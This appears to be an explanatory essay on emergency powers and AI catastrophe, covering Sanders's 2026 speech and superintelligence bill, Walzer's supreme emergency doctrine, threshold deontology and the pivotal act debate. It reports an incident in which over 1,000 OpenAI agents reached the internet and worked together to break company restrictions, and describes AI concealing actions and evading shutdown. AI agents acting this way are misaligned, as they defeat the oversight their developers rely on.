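# Emergency powers and extraordinary measures to avert an AI catastrophe

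## What emergency powers are and why AI has revived the question

Emergency powers are legal powers, wider than the ordinary ones, that an authority may use while a declared danger lasts. Most constitutions provide for them in some form, and where the constitution contains almost nothing about them, as in the United States, legislators have written them into ordinary statutes. Governments usually invoke them during wars, rebellions, floods and epidemics. They may allow a government to ration fuel, close borders, take over a factory or hold people without charge, which its laws would normally forbid. The public accepts this on the understanding that officials will later give the powers up.

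On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress" (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders also spoke about jobs, privacy and children's well-being, but the gravest fear he raised was of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control caused by an AI system or by people using one. To judge whether such a threat could justify emergency powers, and what those powers should look like, we first need to understand how emergency powers work in general.

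### The parts of an emergency power

An emergency power has five parts. The trigger is the kind of danger that allows the power to be used. Someone must then declare that the danger exists. The declaration gives officials powers they otherwise lack. A check lets someone else, usually a legislature or a court, review or overrule what the officials do. The last part is an end, which may be a date, a vote or the passing of the danger.

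Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920, since replaced, had all five. Its trigger was a threat to supplies of food, water, fuel or light, or to transport, on a scale that would deprive the community of the essentials of life. The monarch, on the advice of ministers, declared the emergency by proclamation. Ministers could then make regulations with the force of law, but not to conscript workers or make striking a crime. The regulations lapsed after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them. The proclamation expired after a month, but the government could issue another, so whether the emergency powers ended then depended on the people who decided about renewal.

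An extraordinary measure is any act that ordinary law or morality forbids and that someone defends as necessary to avert a catastrophe. Using an emergency power is one kind of extraordinary measure. These measures differ in who, if anyone, authorised them.

- **Lawful use of an emergency power.** In February 1972, when a miners' strike was running down the coal stocks at power stations, Edward Heath's government proclaimed an emergency under the 1920 Act and restricted the use of electricity.
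- **Official action outside the law.** In 1807 a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* while Congress was in recess. President Thomas Jefferson bought military supplies for which Congress had voted no money, then reported the purchases and sought approval afterwards.
- **Private action without authority.** In 1980 eight peace activists, later known as the Plowshares Eight, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads. They tried to plead in court that the danger of nuclear war justified the damage. A jury convicted them.

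People could object that Heath's restrictions were unwise or too broad, but they had a statute to judge them against and a Parliament to complain to. Jefferson had no statute, but he held an office and answered to Congress for the breach. The activists had only their own judgment that the danger was real and that a hammer was a sensible response. All of these situations could arise with AI. A president might halt the training of a model under an existing law, an official might order a data centre to shut down with no law to rely on, or an engineer might sabotage an employer's system.

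### Two routes to an AI catastrophe

The catastrophe could come about through misuse or through loss of control. In misuse, the AI helps someone do harm, for example by giving them the skill they lack to make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. In loss of control, the system does something its operators do not want and cannot stop, perhaps because it has spread to other computers, concealed what it is doing or evaded the shutdown command. A government would respond to misuse by trying to find the people responsible and cut off their access. In a loss of control, it would have to stop the machines, and the company that built the system might be unable to help.

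Sanders's office offered evidence for both routes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September 2026 announcing a bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. On misuse, the office noted that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and argued that AI could therefore help develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions. That is an inference, and the release doesn't explain the steps from those viruses to such weapons. On loss of control, the office described more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A press release for a bill will pick the most alarming details, and this one reports no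 deaths and no permanent escape, but the incident is still an example of a developer failing for days to notice that its own systems had broken its restrictions.

Neither route suits emergency law well, because that law developed to handle dangers that officials can see and roughly measure, such as a river in flood or an army at the border. Informed people disagree about whether AI poses a danger at all, and those who believe it does disagree about its size. According to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI whom Sanders planned to cite, have warned of human extinction. Even the bill's supporters inside the industry judge the odds differently. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quoted Swante Scholz, a software engineer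 at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, could go extremely right or extremely wrong.

The dispute can extend to events that have already happened. A few weeks before the speech, major outages disrupted banking, air travel, email and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Sanders suggested that they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in the country's infrastructure. The Trump administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks, and the president said he was not worried, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Lawmakers called on Trump to reinstate the Cyber Safety Review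 Board, a Biden-era body, to review the outages. If those outages had been the trigger for an emergency power, its use would have depended on a factual question that no independent body had settled.

Much of the relevant evidence is also private. A few companies own the logs, test results and models, and the public learns of a breach like the one at OpenAI only after someone inside notices it and someone discloses it. An official deciding whether to declare an emergency would depend heavily on information from the firm whose work the declaration might stop. That firm has reasons to play a problem down, and could also have reasons to exaggerate one if the resulting rules would hurt its competitors more.

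Speed is another reason AI has revived the question. Governments usually invoke emergency powers after a harm has begun, and courts and inquiries deal with mistakes later. An AI catastrophe might not leave time to respond or to correct mistakes. This worry is strongest for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, cites this estimate. A doubling is far from a runaway process, but it does mean that a legislature on its usual timetable would be writing rules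 for systems its members had not yet seen.

### The Sanders speech and the stalled bill

Sanders's declaration had no legal effect. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, only the president can formally declare a national emergency, which makes standby powers in other statutes available. Gioino noted that no vote followed the speech. Of the five parts, Sanders had a trigger in mind and a list of powers, but he lacked the authority to declare an emergency.

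A senator who believes that humanity is in danger cannot invoke emergency powers unless the president agrees, and President Donald Trump saw things differently. At the UN General Assembly in September, he repeated his objection to any "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States was winning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His administration was willing to intervene in some cases, and in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

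Sanders wanted Congress to pass a new law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its main provisions would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The bill's scope depends mostly on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This is a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system only has to match human performance. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing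 or undermining the US government.

The bill goes further and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "precursor" characteristics. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, as Roll Call reported. Another is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

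A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce all this. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The department would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

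Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Its argument rests on the sponsors' September statement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the text of a banned trait. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Weaker systems may well be exempt, but his statement does not answer the objection about the leading models. If Reason is right, the permanent part of the bill would cover systems that its sponsors present as only paused.

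Some people who share the sponsors' concern also think the sponsors have overreached. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. He disagrees with the sponsors more about when the power should end than about what should trigger it.

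The bill is not strictly an emergency power, because its ban would be ordinary, permanent legislation. The pause comes closer because it is meant to be temporary, but according to the sponsors' summary, it would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. If Congress underfunded the new department, or the department could not agree on its rules, the pause would continue without anyone having to decide to extend it.

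For now this is hypothetical. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and was still there on the day of the speech. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. It would then need either the signature of a president who has resisted calls for more oversight or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

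In the speech, Giella reported, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" and added, "I would rather be safe than sorry." He also compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. But the state closes the restaurant once it has evidence that people have fallen ill, while Sanders was asking Congress to act before the harm occurs. A government deciding whether to act that early can make two opposite errors. It can wait too long for proof that arrives only with the disaster, or it can create a power that does not go away. AI makes the second error unusually likely. Strikes and floods end, but people will not forget how to build a dangerous system, so an official who wants to keep the power can always say, truthfully, that the danger remains. Protecting against one error tends to expose a country to the other. For example, requiring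 stronger evidence before anyone may declare an emergency makes abuse harder but delay more likely.

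## When averting a catastrophe can justify breaking ordinary rules

Most people believe that some acts are wrong even when they would do good overall, such as a surgeon killing a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Most people also doubt that rules against such acts would still hold if all of humanity were at stake. Philosophers have long argued about whether these two beliefs are consistent. Much of the argument concerns war, because governments at war have killed innocent people on purpose and said they had no choice.

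### Supreme emergency

Winston Churchill called Britain's predicament in 1939 a "supreme emergency", and the American political theorist Michael Walzer later built a doctrine on the phrase. Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a danger close and terrible enough to count as a supreme emergency may override the rule that armies must not deliberately attack civilians.

The doctrine has two tests: the danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". An invasion expected tomorrow fails the second test if the country would lose only one border province, and a murderous regime that might be strong enough to attack in 20 years fails the first. The prospect of losing a war is not enough. Stanley Baldwin, the British politician, wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, regardless of what he has promised. Walzer answers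 that defeat can mean anything from paying an indemnity to the murder of millions, and that we often expect individuals to risk death rather than attack innocent people.

He thinks that a Nazi victory would have been horrifying enough, and that it was imminent from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. During those two years Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and that only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the aircraft sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A crew aiming at a factory would probably miss it and hit the homes around it. In June 1940 British orders still forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, crews were ordered simply to aim at the centre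 of a city, and by early 1942 they were ordered to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories.

Walzer treats the decision to bomb cities as a wager in which leaders knowingly kill innocent people, which is a crime, to try to prevent the immeasurable evil of a German victory. He doesn't estimate the probability of that victory. He says leaders may make the wager only if they have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and if their fear is not "hysterical or self-serving". He defends the early bombing on those terms, with obvious discomfort.

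Walzer thinks this excuse no longer applied after mid-1942. Churchill observed that July that the Soviet Union's damage to the German army and the arrival of American troops and munitions had opened other ways to win. The bombing of cities nevertheless continued and intensified. It killed some 300,000 Germans in all, most of them civilians, and the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. British commanders now argued that the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument because a supreme emergency requires a threat to a people's survival, and winning sooner or with fewer deaths does not meet that standard when victory is already in prospect.

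Walzer uses a related argument against the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, defended the bomb as the way to avoid an invasion that would have killed far more people. But an invasion was necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender, and Walzer thinks it owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. Leaders cannot plead an emergency if they could remove the danger by changing their own policy. The same objection could be made against an AI company that says it must take drastic action because of a race in which it is competing.

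In a later essay, *Emergency ethics* (2004), Walzer writes that people's rights limit what leaders may do in ordinary times. In a supreme emergency, he argues, a "utilitarianism of extremity" applies instead, and leaders may do whatever is militarily necessary, provided it doesn't produce an even worse disaster. He compares the standard of proof to that in a capital case, where a jury looks for overwhelming certainty and would never convict on a 51 per cent probability. He also warns against leaders who are overwhelmed too easily.

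The same essay defines a terrible enough danger as one to "our deepest values and our collective survival". In *Walzer and War*, Calder highlights Walzer's word "ongoingness", which means a community's continued existence as a community, as opposed to its territory, government or prestige. Walzer thinks only the destruction of humanity would be a greater loss than the end of a community. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would therefore meet his test of gravity more clearly than his own central example does.

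The threat in that example came from an enemy, but a loss of control may involve no enemy. In *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, the philosopher Per Sandin (2008) asks whether the doctrine extends to threats that nobody intends. He imagines a farming people whose close contact with pigs and ducks is about to produce a deadly pandemic flu. The farmers don't know this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop the pandemic is to isolate them by force or to force-feed them drugs that will kill some of them. Sandin concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine seems to apply to such a case, but he is much more doubtful that the doctrine is sound.

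One of Sandin's reasons is that Walzer relies on a psychological claim, that we cannot help setting the rules aside when disaster looms, and this may not be true of everyone. Another concerns the proviso about an even worse disaster. Scientists building the first atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it could not, but Sandin asks how anyone acting in an emergency can be sure of such a thing. The chapter *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the further difficulty of whether the enemy may invoke the doctrine too. If everyone who sincerely believes that their community faces destruction may invoke it, it will permit some terrible acts by people who are mistaken.

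Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, arguing that the exemption is tightly limited and fits the value he places on political community. The history of the bombing still gives reason to worry. Even if Walzer is right about 1940, the people who had the power kept using it for nearly three years after the reason for it had gone.

### Threshold deontology and the charge of arbitrariness

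Supreme emergency is one form of threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Threshold deontologists think such a prohibition holds only until the harm of obeying it passes some very high level. The legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that no one may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but that if enough people are in danger, the torture becomes permissible and perhaps even obligatory.

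A rough formula shows how the main positions differ. Let *H* be the harm an act prevents and *h* the harm it causes. A simple consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, allows the act whenever *H* − *h* is greater than zero. An absolutist never allows it. A threshold deontologist allows it when *H* − *h* is greater than some large number *T*.

Alexander objects that *T* is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, an official must let 1,000 people die rather than torture a prisoner, but may torture the prisoner to save 1,001. Nothing in the prohibition on torture explains why one more life should make it permissible. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Heidi Hurd, puts Alexander's worry strongly, saying that thresholds look like alien additions deontologists have made to escape devastating counterexamples.

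Defenders of thresholds can reply that many real distinctions have no sharp boundary. Some men are bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from men who aren't. This reply deals with the puzzle about the thousand-and-first life, but it doesn't explain why consequences that carry no weight against the rule when ten lives are at stake should override it when a million are.

A better reply, which the chapter in Hurd's collection develops, is that obligations differ in strength and people should obey the strongest. The duty not to torture is very strong. The duty to rescue is weaker when few people are in danger, but it grows with their number, and *T* is the point where it becomes the stronger of the two. A drawback is that the duty to rescue must then count for something in every case, even when it is the weaker duty. Cook, in a thesis defending the threshold view, discusses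 the worry that the view is no longer a deontology but a kind of pluralism, in which a person weighs several duties against each other.

Christopher Toner, whose work Sandin discusses, holds that a moral rule may be broken only when keeping it would tend to destroy the institution of morality itself. This makes the threshold much less arbitrary, because the purpose of having moral rules is also the reason for breaking one. The threshold is also very high, and most dangers that politicians call emergencies would fall far below it.

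Human extinction would pass any finite threshold, so the exact location of the line matters little in that case. The difficulty is how to count small reductions in the probability of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering that probability by four percentage points saves 320 million lives in expectation, and lowering it by a thousandth of a percentage point still saves 80,000. If the threshold is measured in expected lives, almost any act with a tiny chance of helping could pass it, and the prohibition would no longer constrain anyone who feared extinction.

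A threshold deontologist can avoid this by also requiring a minimum probability, but that number needs a justification too. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney finds a similar difficulty when people are unsure whether an act would break a moral rule. One proposal lets them act if they think a violation is unlikely enough, and he objects that any particular cut-off seems arbitrary. Walzer's jury standard in effect sets the minimum probability close to certainty, and an AI risk that some experts consider the most likely outcome and others dismiss falls far short of that.

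### Dirty hands

Walzer thinks that a leader who is right to break a rule may still be guilty of a wrong. He made this argument before he wrote about supreme emergency, in *Political Action* (1973), the article that gave the problem of "dirty hands" its name. In it, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. Terrorists have hidden bombs, set to explode within 24 hours, in apartment buildings around the colonial capital. Officials have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and they ask the politician to authorise torture. He gives the order, although he still believes, as he always has, that torture is wrong.

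Utilitarians would say that if the order was right, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about. Some add that it is still useful for him to feel guilty, because people who feel guilty about breaking rules will break them less often. Walzer replies that someone who is convinced that he did nothing wrong, and that his guilt is merely useful, will tend to stop feeling it. Walzer himself thinks the rule against torture stays in force even as the politician overrides it. The politician's defence is partly a justification, which denies fault, and partly an excuse, which admits it.

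The torture case falls well short of a supreme emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that the case involves hundreds of lives, whereas Walzer's later doctrine requires a threat to whole peoples or their ways of life. In his other 1973 example, a candidate merely makes a corrupt deal with a ward boss to win an election. If dirty hands are this common in politics, a leader's confession to having them does not show that the act was necessary.

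Walzer leans towards the view that a leader who breaks a moral rule for good reasons should still be punished, much as people who openly disobey a law accept the punishment. He draws this idea from a play by Albert Camus, whose heroes kill for a political cause and then accept their own execution, though he thinks the play goes to extremes. Politicians rarely face such punishment, because no one has the authority to punish them for doing what their office seemed to require. Britain's treatment of Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from early 1942, was a crude substitute. Harris did not receive a peerage, as other famous commanders did, and Westminster Abbey has a plaque naming the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for the bomber pilots, who suffered far heavier losses. Walzer finds this unfair to Harris, since Churchill deserved a full share of the blame. He still prefers it to celebrating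 the bombing raids, because it did a little to restore the rule they had broken.

Critics can fairly say that guilt does nothing for the victims and is easy to fake. Walzer himself distrusts the "suffering servant", the leader who talks about the agony of his duty while setting his own penalty. A more reliable sign of seriousness is a willingness to accept what others impose, such as full disclosure, a trial or the loss of office. An official who unlawfully shut down a data centre to stop a dangerous AI, and then destroyed the records, would fail this test even if the shutdown was right.

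### The conditions, and how AI strains them

Writers in this tradition disagree about why a catastrophe can justify breaking a rule, but their conditions overlap a good deal. Most require that the harm be grave and imminent, that no milder alternative exist, that breaking the rule have a reasonable hope of success, and that the harm done be proportionate to the harm prevented. Just war theorists add that someone with legitimate authority must make the decision. Lawyers apply many of the same tests when a defendant pleads necessity.

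An AI catastrophe would be grave by definition, but imminence is much harder to establish because nobody can say when, or whether, the catastrophe would happen. Walzer himself relaxes the imminence requirement when he discusses which threats justify a country in attacking first. He argues that the country need not wait until an attack is imminent, and requires a "sufficient threat" instead. Such a threat has three parts: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk.

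Walzer's example is the Six-Day War of June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that if war came it would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't intend to start the fighting, but he still defends Israel's first strike. Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long, so Israel grew weaker with every week it waited.

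AI fits two of these three requirements reasonably well. Companies are actively building more capable systems, and waiting could magnify the risk if a later system were harder to stop. But in the loss-of-control case nobody intends the harm. Walzer wants evidence of intent because without it we end up attacking people engaged in legitimate activities, which is how most AI engineers would describe their work. Misuse comes closer to his model when there is evidence that a particular group is trying to build a weapon.

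Drastic action may also not yet be a last resort, since Sanders's bill was still in committee in early December and most of the ordinary tools of regulation remain untried. Supporters can argue that legislation may come too late, but "too late" has no clear meaning without a date. Success is also uncertain, because shutting down one company's project would leave its rivals running, and they might catch up.

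The requirement that a danger be imminent also conflicts here with the requirement that the measure work. Once an AI has copied itself to thousands of computers, there may be no measure left that works, so waiting for clear imminence may rule out every action that could succeed. But dropping the imminence requirement would let people justify extreme measures against any technology that might one day be terrible. It seems more sensible to match the measure to the evidence, so that uncertain dangers justify easily reversed measures such as inspections or short pauses, and only much stronger evidence justifies anything permanent.

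### Weighing one catastrophe against another

Proportion is the condition that most invites arithmetic. The example below is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A government could cut it to 6% by giving one agency permanent control of every large data centre, but this would add a 3% chance that whoever controls the agency sets up a permanent tyranny. If the catastrophe has a badness of 1 and the tyranny a badness of *t*, the expected harm is 0.10 without the measure and 0.06 + 0.03*t* with it. The measure therefore reduces expected harm only if the tyranny would be less than about 1.33 times as bad as the catastrophe.

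The general rule is that the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how bad the catastrophe would be, must exceed the increase in the chance of tyranny, multiplied by how bad tyranny would be. In the table, one point represents a 1% chance of the catastrophe.

| Added chance of tyranny | Badness of tyranny | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
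| 3% | Half as bad | 10 points | 7.5 points | Better by 2.5 |
| 3% | Equally bad | 10 points | 9 points | Better by 1 |
| 5% | Half as bad | 10 points | 8.5 points | Better by 1.5 |
| 5% | Equally bad | 10 points | 11 points | Worse by 1 |

If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, a change of two percentage points in the risk of tyranny is enough to reverse the verdict, and nobody can estimate either risk that precisely. An error of the same size about the benefit also reverses it. If the measure cuts the chance of catastrophe by two points instead of four, the total rises to 11 points even with a 3% risk of tyranny.

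The people who supply the estimates will often be the ones who want the power. Walzer complains in *Emergency ethics* that in politics and war we exaggerate our own benefit and understate or ignore the harm to others. A threshold deontologist would also reject a measure that violates people's rights for a slight net gain, because the threshold requires far more than that. The inequality is most useful for rejecting proposals, because a measure that fails even on its supporters' own estimates can be ruled out without settling the deeper disagreement.

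### The pivotal act

The most extreme proposal of this kind, the "pivotal act", came from people worried about AI and involved no government. A pivotal act is a single forceful act, usually done with a powerful AI, that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the case for it in his June 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

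Yudkowsky argues that an AGI will probably kill everyone unless its makers have aligned it, meaning that they have made its goals reliably match what they intend. Even if one careful group succeeds, a careless group could build an unaligned system six months or a year later, so someone must stop all the other projects. He argues that no mild act would be enough. Using a chatbot to improve public debate would be safe, but it wouldn't stop a determined competitor. An AI able to stop every competitor would have to be powerful, and therefore dangerous in itself. His example of an act that would work was to "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI.

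The computer scientist Andrew Critch agreed about the danger but not the remedy. His main objection, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), is that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. If a laboratory intends to destroy everyone else's hardware, its competitors will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they will work less safely as they hurry to finish first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders for the greater good, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Critch expected the distrust to spread among the staff as the group grew, and to drive away outside partners who might have helped.

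His racing objection changes the starting point of the worked example. If rivals respond to the plan by cutting corners, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 10% to 13% before anyone acts. A measure that then removes four points leaves it at 9%. Adding the 3% risk of tyranny brings the total to 12 points if tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, or 10.5 if it is half as bad. Both totals are worse than the 10 points if the plan had never been made.

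Critch also pointed out that even if someone needs to stop dangerous projects, it doesn't follow that the first laboratory to build an AGI must do it. That laboratory would probably develop other startling capabilities along the way, and it could demonstrate them to influential outsiders and help governments to regulate. He proposed a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each contribute part of the change. His example was a much more secure internet, together with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI by electromagnetic pulse. He claimed that trying this would be safer and more practical than leaving the change to one institution, but did not promise that so many parties would manage to cooperate.

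Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening, and that Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague. This is a strong argument against the example, but a much weaker one against the objection about racing, which holds whether or not Critch has a better plan.

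Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, defended pivotal acts on different grounds. He argued that it matters very little whether a policy seems presumptuous when the alternative is the death of every human being. A fire brigade puts out the fire before asking for everyone's views. He applied this argument only to preventing extinction in the near future, not to curing cancer or ending hunger. He also pressed critics to say what they would do when ordinary consumers could train a world-destroying AI on a home computer. He usually had in mind an act less violent than burning chips, in which an aligned AGI would help scientists run fast simulations of human brains, and the simulated people would then work out how to build a safer and more capable AI.

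The comparison with a fire brigade is weaker than it looks. Firefighters can break down a door because the law gave them that power in advance, the neighbours can usually see the smoke, and a false alarm leaves the owner with only a broken door. A laboratory that carried out a pivotal act would have none of these advantages. Bensinger's question about home computers is harder to answer. If he is right about where the technology is heading, even a cautious government will eventually need some way of stopping people and will have to decide how much force to use.

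The pivotal act does badly on two of the usual conditions, success and proportion. It relies on a new and very powerful AI doing exactly what its makers want the first time they use it on such a large scale. If they have made a mistake about alignment, the act could itself cause the catastrophe, the "even worse disaster" that Walzer's proviso rules out. The act is also open to Walzer's objection to Hiroshima, since a laboratory that races to build AGI so that it can stop the race has helped to create the emergency it uses as its justification. If several groups think this way, the most overconfident may act first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

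Both of the act's defenders have since moved towards agreements between states. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and in a 2025 book with his colleague Nate Soares he argued for an international treaty to enforce such a halt. Bensinger has written that he no longer considers AI-enabled pivotal acts the best path. He came to doubt that researchers can solve alignment in time, and now favours international bans on dangerous technology and research to make people better able to handle it one day. Critch later urged more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI" among people worried about AI.

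The change owes more to pessimism about alignment than to Critch's objections. A group that cannot trust its own AI has no means of carrying out the act. A treaty would still be a large improvement by Critch's standards, because governments have an authority that a laboratory lacks and can negotiate in the open. But it would still raise the questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch. Someone would have to inspect the computers of countries that refused to sign, and decide what to do if those countries kept building. Yudkowsky answered in 2023 that states should be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

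## The Roman dictatorship: a power limited by task and time

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic had an emergency office established before any danger arose. Rome normally divided power among many elected officials, headed by two consuls who served for one year and could block each other. When this arrangement was too slow, a consul could name a dictator, a single commander who outranked everyone else until he had dealt with the problem.

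The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, held by roughly 70 men. None of them seized control of the state. The modern meaning of "dictator" comes from Sulla and Caesar, two generals who took the title more than a century later.

### How the Romans appointed a dictator

The Senate, a council of former officials that could advise but not command, usually began the process by asking the consuls to name a dictator. They almost always agreed, though Devereaux knows of one refusal, in 431 BC. One consul then chose the dictator, at night and in silence, and could pick anyone except himself. In 249 BC Publius Claudius Pulcher, furious that the Senate wanted a dictator after he had bungled a command, named his own freed slave. The appointment was valid, but the Romans soon made the man resign.

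Every dictator received a stated task. The most common was "for the business to be done", which in practice meant fighting a war. Many other tasks were minor, such as holding games and establishing religious festivals. Dictators also presided over elections when both consuls were away. They did this twelve times during the first war against Carthage and eight times during the second. In 216 BC, after a large part of the Senate had died at the battle of Cannae, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator solely to choose new senators. He chose them, dismissed his attendants at once and slipped away into the crowd, according to Plutarch's *Fabius Maximus*.

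The dictator appointed a deputy, called the master of the horse, whose term ended with the dictator's but whom the dictator could not dismiss. Under this arrangement, one man normally held command. But in 217 BC, during the war with Hannibal, the people disliked the caution of the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus and voted to give his deputy, Marcus Minucius, equal powers. Fabius soon had to rescue Minucius from Hannibal's army.

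Ancient writers disagree about what happened to the other magistrates when a dictator took office. The Greek historian Polybius, in a passage quoted in Novo Scriptorium's *Extreme conditions impose extreme measures* (2020), wrote that they all left office except the tribunes, whom the common people elected to protect them and who could block official acts. Devereaux thinks the others stayed and took the dictator's orders, and stories of individual dictators support him, because consuls still lead armies in them. The dictator could not make laws without a vote of the people, and he needed the Senate's approval to spend public money. He also needed permission to ride a horse, an old rule that Plutarch suggests the Romans may have kept to show that a man with a tyrant's power still depended on them.

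It was less clear whether anyone could appeal against a dictator's punishments. In about 325 BC the dictator Lucius Papirius tried to execute his master of the horse for fighting a battle against orders, though he had won it. The soldiers came close to mutiny and the case went to the people. According to the Roman historian Livy's *Ab urbe condita*, Papirius warned that if the tribunes and the people interfered, they would destroy the dictatorship. The tribunes and the people then begged him to spare the man, and he did, so nobody had to decide whether they could have overruled him.

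The tribunes had more success with Lucius Manlius. In 363 BC, a consul named him dictator to drive a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple, a ritual meant to end a plague. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* notes that this is the earliest securely dated dictatorship of its kind. Manlius wanted to lead a war instead and began conscripting soldiers harshly, but all the tribunes resisted and he gave up the office.

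### Cincinnatus and the reliability of Livy

The most famous dictator, Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus, took office in 458 BC, when a neighbouring people, the Aequi, had surrounded a consul and his army in their camp. Five horsemen escaped to Rome with the news. Envoys from the Senate found Cincinnatus working on his farm of about two and a half acres, and he sent his wife to fetch his toga so that he would be properly dressed to hear them.

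The next day Cincinnatus closed the shops, suspended all civil business and ordered every man of military age to report by sunset with five days' food and twelve stakes. The army reached the enemy at midnight, dug a trench around the besiegers and fixed the stakes in it. The Aequi, under attack from both sides, surrendered. Cincinnatus returned in triumph and resigned on the sixteenth day of a term that could have lasted six months.

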